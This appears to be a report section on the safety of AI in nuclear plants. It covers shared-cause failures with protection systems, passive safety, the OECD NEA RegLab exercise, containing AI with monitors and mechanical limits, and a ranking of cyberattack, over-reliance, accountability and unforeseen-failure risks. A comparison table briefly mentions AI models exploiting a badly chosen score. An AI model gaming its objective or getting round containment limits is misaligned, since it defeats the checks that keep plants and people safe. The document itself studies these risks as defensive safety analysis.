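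Nobody has measured the fraction of failures that have a shared cause for an AI and a reactor's protection system. For duplicate equipment, analysts often assume between 1 and 10 per cent. The fraction should be lower for an AI and a protection system, because they are much less alike than two copies of the same valve. But by the testing formula given earlier, proving from experience alone that it is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 hazardous actions with no joint failure. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the systems are independent, and a hidden link between them would make that argument wrong without anyone noticing.

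Nor does the calculation apply to a deliberate attack on both layers.

### What the layers could share

The table lists the main ways in which an AI and a protection system could fail together.

| What they share | How it could defeat both | How engineers can reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A blocked line makes the level readings too high. The AI cuts the flow, and the protection system does not start because it receives the same readings | Give the protection system its own sensors, some of them of a different type |
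| Networks | A flood of messages delays the AI's data and the signal to shut down | Use separate wiring and one-way links |
| Suppliers | Both contain the same faulty software component | Choose different suppliers and check who supplies them |
| Maintenance | The same team makes the same calibration error on both | Use different teams and work on different days |
| Design assumptions | Engineers use one inaccurate simulation to train the AI and to choose the shutdown limits | Have a separate team repeat the analysis, and compare it with tests on the plant |
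| One attacker | An intruder misleads the AI and disables the protection system | Build the protection system so that no network can change it |

Shared assumptions are the hardest to remove, because separate teams often make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

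A second AI may not be a good back-up for the first. Developers can train the two models on different parts of the data, or on the same data in a different order, but Adelard warns that the effect is unpredictable and that developers would have to test each version separately. Both models would still inherit any error in the requirements or the training data.

An AI can also weaken the protection system through maintenance, without any connection to the controls. Many protective parts stand idle, so a fault may go unnoticed until the next test. For a part that develops such faults at a low, steady rate:

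average probability of failure on demand ≈ faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A part that averages 0.0002 faults a year and is tested yearly has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. If an AI that plans maintenance recommends testing every two years, and the licensee agrees, the chance doubles to 1 in 5,000. Analysts who looked only at the control room would miss this increase.

In 2017, intruders used a malicious program called Triton to get into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over it. The case shows that attackers may be able to reach a separate safety system if its software can be changed over a network. It is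 weaker evidence about reactors whose protection systems use analogue electronics or have no incoming connection.

### Passive safety and small reactors

Passive safety needs no computer, sensor or network, so it has much less in common with an AI. In 1986, with Experimental Breeder Reactor II at full power, engineers disabled the automatic shutdown of this small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho and switched off its main coolant pumps. As the reactor heated, its materials expanded and more neutrons escaped, so the chain reaction died down within minutes. Natural circulation removed the remaining heat, and the fuel was undamaged. An AI that stopped the pumps by mistake would have caused much the same event.

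An AI might instead pull the control rods out too quickly. In January 1961, a worker doing maintenance on SL-1, a 3-megawatt US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled the central rod much too far by hand. The power surged within a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three men there. The army had built SL-1 as a prototype for remote Arctic bases, which are much like the sites microreactor developers have in mind today. Later designs limit the effect that any one rod can have. A licensee that gave an AI control of the rods should limit their speed and travel mechanically, not just through software settings that an update could change.

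A small reactor also produces less heat after shutdown and contains less radioactive material that could escape. One that produces 15 megawatts of heat has a 200th of the output of a 3,000-megawatt reactor. The smaller reactor's decay heat is about 1 megawatt just after shutdown and 75 kilowatts a day later, and a suitable design can lose this heat through the walls of the vessel. It also contains roughly a 200th as much iodine-131, a short-lived fission product that can cause thyroid cancer. The advantage is smaller for caesium-137, which contaminates land for decades. Caesium-137 builds up for as long as the fuel stays in the reactor, and some microreactors would run for years without refuelling.

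This limits how bad one accident can be, whatever the AI does, even if someone has tampered with it. The NRC's proposed dose limit for microreactors relies on the same principle. But a microreactor may be much closer to people than a large plant, and may have fewer barriers around it. If fifty reactors use the same AI and each averages 0.001 unprotected events a year, the fleet would average about one every 20 years.

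Passive cooling protects only the fuel in the reactor. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999, workers poured too much uranium solution into a tank and started a chain reaction that continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of them died. The tank had no control rods and no automatic shutdown. If an AI moved fuel or mixed solutions, that work would need separate physical safeguards, such as a tank of a shape and size in which a chain reaction cannot start.

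In security, the safe state is not always obvious. Adelard suggests that a face-recognition system could err on the side of refusing entry. That keeps thieves out, but it could also lock out a repair crew in an emergency. Theft matters more for many new reactor designs because their fuel contains a higher proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, though still less than weapons normally contain.

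Passive safety systems also don't replace the electricity lost when a reactor shuts down, so a hospital or military base that depends on one reactor needs a separate generator or a connection to the grid.

### The RegLab exercise

Regulators have tried out these arguments on an imaginary plant through RegLab, a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Regulators, licensees and technology companies work through a hypothetical case before anyone applies for permission. About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

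The AI in their case would monitor live data from many sensors and flag behaviour that operators did not expect. It was meant to detect faults early, manage changing risks, schedule maintenance and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants also wrote a mock case for the plant's safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons), and examined it over two workshops.

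Running closer to the limits is the most difficult of the four purposes. An AI that only warns of faults adds a layer of protection. If it misses a fault, the plant is no worse off than it would be without the AI, as long as people keep checking. But if the licensee uses the AI's warnings to justify a smaller safety margin, the plant's safety depends on those warnings. A missed fault then leaves less room for error, even though the AI still moves no equipment.

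The participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. Nuclear News adds that they suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion alongside conventional methods. They also wanted tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for.

OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* concludes that explanations of an AI's decisions help to justify its use but are not enough where the consequences for safety are high, and that defence in depth remains the foundation. The project's participants also wanted auditable reasons from the AI and well-governed, representative data.

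This supports requiring containment but provides little evidence that containment works, because the participants had no real AI to test and measured no failure rates. They recommended further work on the practical boundaries for AI and on how to use defence in depth against the risks that remain. Their agreement still matters because the regulators involved in the project include those of the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan. A licensee that proposed to rely on explanations alone would probably struggle to persuade them.

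RegLab had not yet dealt with attackers in the same depth. *International RegLab Project* (Smeatham and Sefta, 2025) listed AI and cybersecurity among the topics planned for 2026 and 2027. A second group met in Korea in May 2026, with about 40 people from eight countries, according to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop*.

### Containment and the four risks

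Containment is most effective against unforeseen failures. A physical stop on a valve works just as well whether or not analysts predicted the mistake. Containment works only if the AI has few outputs and the plant has a safe state that simple equipment can reach.

A cyberattack is harder to contain, because the intruder can look for anything the safety layers have in common. Fixed mechanical limits and a protection system that no network can change would still prevent the worst consequences, but they would not stop an intruder from stealing information or repeatedly shutting the reactor down.

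Containment helps against over-reliance if the operators' mistake pushes the plant past a limit and they do not interfere with the protection system. It does not help if they follow wrong advice to override that system, or if engineers accept a flawed safety analysis. Containment may even encourage over-reliance, because a manager who believes the protection system will catch every error has less reason to insist on a good AI or an alert crew. The protection system would then have to act more often.

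Of the four risks, containment does least to solve loss of accountability. A monitor can prevent damage without anyone learning why the AI gave the dangerous command. If the monitor hands control to a person at the last moment, that handover is another decision someone must answer for, and the person who took over may get the blame.

Containment makes part of the accountability problem easier. A monitor follows written rules, so it can record which command it blocked and which limit the command would have broken. An investigator can then ask the named engineer who chose the limit to defend it, which is more useful than prompting the model to explain its command.

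However, most of an AI's decisions will stay within the limits. It might wear out a pump in two years instead of ten, or shut the reactor down on the coldest night of the winter, without giving the monitor a reason to intervene. The RegLab participants saw that responsibility could also shift if regulators had access to live plant data. An inspector who had the same readings as the operators and did nothing might share the blame.

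## How the four risks compare and combine

People in the nuclear industry disagree about which danger of AI matters most. Their answers depend on their jobs and the kind of AI they have in mind, so surveys are better evidence of what worries people than of how serious each risk is.

### What people in the industry fear

*Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (Dudenhoeffer, 2025), a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), reports a survey in which people from across the sector picked their top three concerns about using AI. The most common were data loss or leakage, poor data quality and privacy. Respondents also considered the exposure of sensitive data the biggest barrier to adopting AI at work.

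Dudenhoeffer, a cybersecurity consultant who used to lead the IAEA's computer security programme, sent the survey to people active in organisations such as the IAEA and the World Institute for Nuclear Security. Many of them work in security. He considers their views relevant because security staff often assess new digital technology before a plant accepts it, but he calls the sample small.

The respondents' main reason for adopting AI was data analysis and research, which suggests that they were thinking more of office tools than of controllers. An office tool that reads confidential documents can leak them, so data loss is a reasonable concern. But it differs from sabotage and doesn't require an attacker, since an employee can paste a confidential drawing into a public chatbot. Poor data quality is closer to unforeseen failures, because a model trained on bad data can make unexpected mistakes.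 One respondent cited preserving human skills as a reason not to adopt AI.

Dudenhoeffer compares these answers with a Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 2,000 people in many industries. Those respondents also ranked poor data first, but they put lack of transparency second and data loss only seventh. He suggests that nuclear organisations may worry more about leaks because their information is more sensitive.

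People who assess reactor safety give different answers. According to OECD NEA, the RegLab participants saw two major challenges: explaining the AI's output and assuring the quality of its data. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025) reviews the research literature for Sweden's regulator, with a focus on safety analysis. Its summary lists four key challenges, none of them cyberattack: data quality, validation, explainability and fitting the models to the operators' work.

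In a joint paper on AI, the Canadian, British and American regulators called for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI (Kraev, 2024, *Nuclear Regulators Call For ‘Right Balance Of Trust’ With Human Operators*). Verma and Williams fear that regulators and researchers could lose skills too, not just operators. They also note that nuclear engineers and students increasingly use generative AI to analyse data and write technical reports, which could make the work less rigorous, and that few people document this use.

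Experts on nuclear weapons have different priorities. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. It drew three main risks from the interviews, none of them about running a power plant: new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new routes to nuclear escalation, and a greater danger of proliferation and terrorism.

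Ships' officers, like reactor operators, must decide whether to follow automated advice. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), maritime professionals worked through collision-avoidance scenarios and rated their trust in the automation. They neither rejected nor strongly endorsed statements that it was trustworthy. Older and more experienced participants did not appear to trust it less, though the data were too limited for a firm conclusion. A licensee therefore shouldn't assume that its veteran operators will be more sceptical of automation.

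### Likelihood, severity and detection

The table compares the four risks by the evidence for them. N marks an entry based mainly on nuclear evidence, O one based on evidence from other industries, and J one based on judgement.

| | Cyberattack | Over-reliance | Loss of accountability | Unforeseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it has happened | Many intrusions at nuclear sites, and one known takeover of control equipment, at Natanz (N) | Experiments with doctors and pilots (O); mixed results from nuclear crews using conventional automation (N) | Uber's test driver convicted, but nobody else at the company charged (O) | Reactor shutdowns caused by conventional digital equipment (N); AI models that exploited a badly chosen score (O) |
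| Worst plausible consequence | A damaged core and a release, if the intruder also disables the protection system (J) | The same, if the crew follow wrong advice to override emergency cooling (J) | A repeat of an accident whose cause nobody found (J) | A damaged core and a release, if the same cause disables the protection system (J) |
| Speed | Apparently years of preparation at Natanz (N), but possibly seconds once an intruder can give commands (J) | Months or years to develop (O), then minutes for one wrong decision (J) | No visible effect until something goes wrong (J) | Seconds in a controller, years in a maintenance plan (J) |
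| Chance of detection before harm | Poor if the intruder can falsify the readings, as at Natanz (N) | Fair if the licensee tests its crews with planted errors, otherwise poor (J) | Good, because an inspector can check the records and job descriptions in advance (J) | Poor for the weakness itself, but good for its effects if they cross a limit slowly (J) |
| Who can do most to reduce it | Plant designers, the licensee's security staff and suppliers (J) | The licensee, through staffing, training and screen design (J) | Regulators, and the licensee through its contracts (J) | Designers, who decide what the AI may do (J) |

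Cyberattack is the best documented of the four risks in the nuclear industry, but the evidence comes from plants where no AI controlled the reactor. The best experiments on over-reliance come from medicine and aviation. All the entries for the worst consequence are judgements, because AI has had too little authority in nuclear plants to cause accidents that anyone could study.

Over-reliance is probably the most likely of the four risks wherever people have to approve an AI's work. People stop checking an AI that performs well for long enough, so over-reliance can develop without an attacker or a rare fault. Cyberattack has the worst potential consequences, because an intruder can choose the moment and attack several layers of protection at once. The likelihood of an unforeseen failure is the hardest to estimate, since testers can't sample conditions they don't know about.

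Loss of accountability can let the same failure happen again, though it does not damage a reactor by itself. Suppose fifty small reactors use the same AI, and a hidden fault in it shuts each of them down once in ten years on average. The fleet would have about fifty of these shutdowns in a decade, and the cooling systems would have to work each time. The licensee can prevent nearly all of them if investigators find the cause after the first one, but not if the records are too poor to find it.

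### How the order changes with the plant

The same risk can be minor at one facility and dominant at another. The following ranking is based on judgement and covers only harm from radiation, not lost electricity or stolen documents.

| Rank | AI adviser at a large reactor | Remotely run microreactor | Autonomous robot handling nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over-reliance | Cyberattack | Unforeseen failures |
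| 2 | Unforeseen failures | Unforeseen failures | Cyberattack |
| 3 | Loss of accountability | Loss of accountability | Loss of accountability |
| 4 | Cyberattack | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |

The adviser at the large reactor receives plant data through a one-way link and suggests diagnoses to the crew. It can't operate any equipment, so an unforeseen error can do harm only if the crew believe the advice, which makes over-reliance a greater risk than the error itself. The harm could be severe because the crew have the authority to reduce emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, and a large core contains far more radioactive material than a small one.

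Cyberattack comes last here because an intruder would have to deceive the crew as well as the AI. Cyberattack would come first if the ranking covered stolen information, in line with the VCDNP survey. It would also move up if the supplier persuaded the licensee to replace the one-way link with a two-way one.

At the microreactor, the AI adjusts the power itself, and a distant control centre needs a working link to it. An intruder in that centre might reach dozens of reactors, and so could a flawed update. The consequences at each reactor should be much smaller if it cools itself and has mechanical limits on its control rods. Its safety then doesn't depend on an alert operator, so over-reliance ranks last. If the design needed someone to start a pump after a shutdown, over-reliance would rank second, because a person watching ten reactors would have little practice at any of them. Accountability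 is more complicated than at a traditional plant because the owner, the control centre, the AI company and the network provider are all involved. The OECD NEA has chosen remote operations as the next RegLab topic, with virtual workshops planned for later in 2026.

For the robot, the main difficulty is the physical world. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that mobile robots often map their surroundings while tracking their own position on the map. They match what their sensors detect to landmarks they have already recorded, and a wrong match can make both the map and the position badly wrong. This mistake seems especially easy to make in a store full of identical containers. The robot might then put a container in the wrong place, and if the material can sustain a chain reaction, placing containers too close together could start one. Racks that physically keep the containers apart would prevent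 that.

Cyberattack ranks second for the robot because nuclear material also needs protection against theft and diversion. International inspectors check that the amount of material at a site matches the records. If an intruder could alter the robot's records, the inspectors might not notice missing material. Verma and Williams warn that safety, security and these safeguards affect one another in complex and sometimes contradictory ways, and that different authorities often regulate them. A robot that satisfied the safety regulator could therefore still cause problems for the other authorities.

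The robot's great advantage is sparing workers from radiation, but Adelard points out that a licensee also has to consider how people would recover from its failures. In an invented example, a worker receives 0.01 rem each time he moves a container, and freeing a stuck robot exposes workers to 1 rem in total.

| | Radiation dose from moving 200 containers |
|---|---|
| Workers do it by hand | 2 rem |
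| The robot gets stuck once in 200 moves | 1 rem |
| The robot gets stuck once in 50 moves | 4 rem |

The robot halves the dose in one case and doubles it in the other, though it works correctly 98 per cent of the time even in the worse case. Adelard considers that automation probably cannot be justified when failure or recovery is far more hazardous than the original task. It also suggests that several small autonomous vehicles could replace a large human-driven one, so that a single crash does less damage. But if they all run the same software, one fault could stop or misdirect them all.

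The ranking also depends on how much the AI is allowed to do. In May 2026, the second RegLab group compared AI agents that plan maintenance under human supervision with agents that plan it fully autonomously. The agents had to follow the American industry's procedures for equipment reliability and work planning. The OECD NEA has promised a public report, which could be nuclear regulators' first detailed comparison of AI doing the same job at two levels of autonomy.

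### One event with all four risks

The four risks can also follow one another in a single event. In an invented example, an AI adviser monitors the pumps at a large reactor, and false readings make a healthy pump seem about to fail. The AI recommends stopping the pump, the crew agree, and the plant loses part of its cooling.

| What happens | Risk involved | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
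| False readings reach the AI | Cyberattack, or an unforeseen failure if a sensor has broken | A comparison with a sensor that uses separate wiring |
| The AI gives a wrong but plausible diagnosis | Unforeseen failure | A check of the diagnosis against fixed rules or a model of the pump's physics |
| The crew accept it and stop the pump | Over-reliance | A diagnosis by one operator, from other instruments, before seeing the AI's |
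| The plant's records show only that an operator stopped the pump | Loss of accountability | A protected copy of the AI's inputs, its advice and the version of the model |

If everything else fails and cooling drops far enough, the protection system should shut the reactor down. Even then, the operator who stopped the pump may get the blame, because nobody else appears in the records.

This chain is dangerous because the diagnosis is plausible. Adelard notes that some AI errors have no visible symptoms, and that a wrong but highly plausible output is hard to distinguish from a right one. The crew can't count on spotting an error from the AI's output alone, so they need evidence that didn't pass through the AI.

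A rough calculation shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose that false readings occur 100 times, a separate sensor reveals 80 per cent of them, the AI misdiagnoses 80 per cent of the rest, and the crew accept half of those diagnoses:

100 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 wrong decisions

If the crew check the AI's advice only against the same false readings, they might accept 95 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, and the total rises to about 15. If the supposedly separate sensor also sends its signal through the network that carries the false readings, it reveals nothing:

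100 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 wrong decisions

The plant has the same number of safeguards in every case, but the total rises almost tenfold because two of them now depend on the data they were meant to check.

Operators don't need to understand an error before they act on it. Adelard distinguishes between suspecting an error, confirming it and finding its cause. It wants operators to feel able to challenge the AI even if an investigation then finds no fault. In the example, an operator who found the diagnosis odd could disregard the AI, keep the pump running and send someone to listen to it. That takes a few minutes and works equally well whether the cause is an intruder or a broken sensor.

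The missing record makes the aftermath worse. If investigators can't recover the data the AI received, they may not be able to tell whether someone attacked the plant or a sensor failed. They could replace the sensor and leave an intruder in the network, or keep the reactor shut for weeks looking for an intruder when the sensor had simply failed. Good records would help prevent a second event, although they would not have saved the pump.

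### Safeguards that work against each other

Most of these safeguards have a cost beyond money, because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another.

More human checking should catch more of the AI's mistakes, and it makes clear who approved what, but it also takes time. If one person supervises ten reactors, each reactor's AI needs approval six times an hour, and a proper check takes two minutes, the checks add up to 120 minutes every hour. The supervisor will have to approve some requests without reading them properly. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overload operators and lead them to respond late or misinterpret information. Human approval therefore works better when the licensee reserves it for the few actions that could do serious harm and relies on fixed limits for the rest.

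A licensee could also reverse the roles, so that the operator decides and the AI raises an alarm when its output conflicts with the decision. Adelard thinks this might reduce errors in frequent or monotonous work. However, operators who expect the AI to catch their mistakes may become less careful, and managers may conclude that the AI could do the job alone.

Introducing an AI gradually has a similar drawback. Adelard suggests that in critical uses the AI might at first act only when someone asks it to. This gives the licensee evidence before extending the AI's authority, but the early tasks will probably be easy. People may come to trust the AI on these tasks and then keep trusting it on others where it is much less reliable.

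More sensors and data links make it easier to notice a worn pump, a stolen container or an AI that has started to drift. VCDNP expects connected sensors to improve maintenance and perimeter monitoring, but warns that they also add cyber vulnerabilities. The conflict between monitoring and cybersecurity is worst for a remotely operated reactor, which can't rely on one-way links because it has to receive commands.

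More explanation helps investigators, but a fluent explanation can persuade operators to accept a wrong diagnosis. It can also weaken security, because an AI may have to refer to the plant's drawings, weak points and past faults to justify its advice. The logs that let investigators reconstruct a decision would also interest an intruder. Regulators have the same difficulty with their own AI tools. A participant in a workshop described by the NEA said that countries had remarkably similar experiences with data security and with keeping people in charge. Licensees can reduce these problems by giving operators a short reason they can check and storing the full record separately, where few people can read it and nobody can alter it.

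Simpler models are another way to get explanations. Adelard notes that a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, is easier to follow than a neural network but may perform less well. A licensee that chose the simpler model might have to accept more errors, but it would understand them. That is often worthwhile in a nuclear plant, because a known weakness is easier to guard against than an unknown one.

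Stricter limits on the AI's actions reduce the harm from both intruders and unforeseen failures, and have the fewest side effects on the other risks. Their main drawback is that they restrict what the AI can do for the plant. Adelard warns that confining an AI to a known set of safe outputs may remove much of the reason for using it. Tight limits also interrupt the AI more often. Without a simple back-up controller, a person who has been monitoring ten screens with little happening on them must take over each time.

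Training involves a similar choice. Adelard says that a model trained on a narrow range of conditions may be more accurate within that range, while one trained on a wider range may cope better as the plant changes but be less accurate day to day. The narrow model therefore suits a plant whose limits keep it close to familiar conditions and whose staff can regularly retrain and retest the model. A remote reactor that must run for years between visits would be better off with the wider one.

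Some respondents to Dudenhoeffer's survey avoided these choices because they saw no real need to replace their current methods with AI. An ordinary level controller that works well is a poor candidate for replacement. The case for AI is stronger where it takes people out of a radioactive room or finds a leak that existing instruments would miss.
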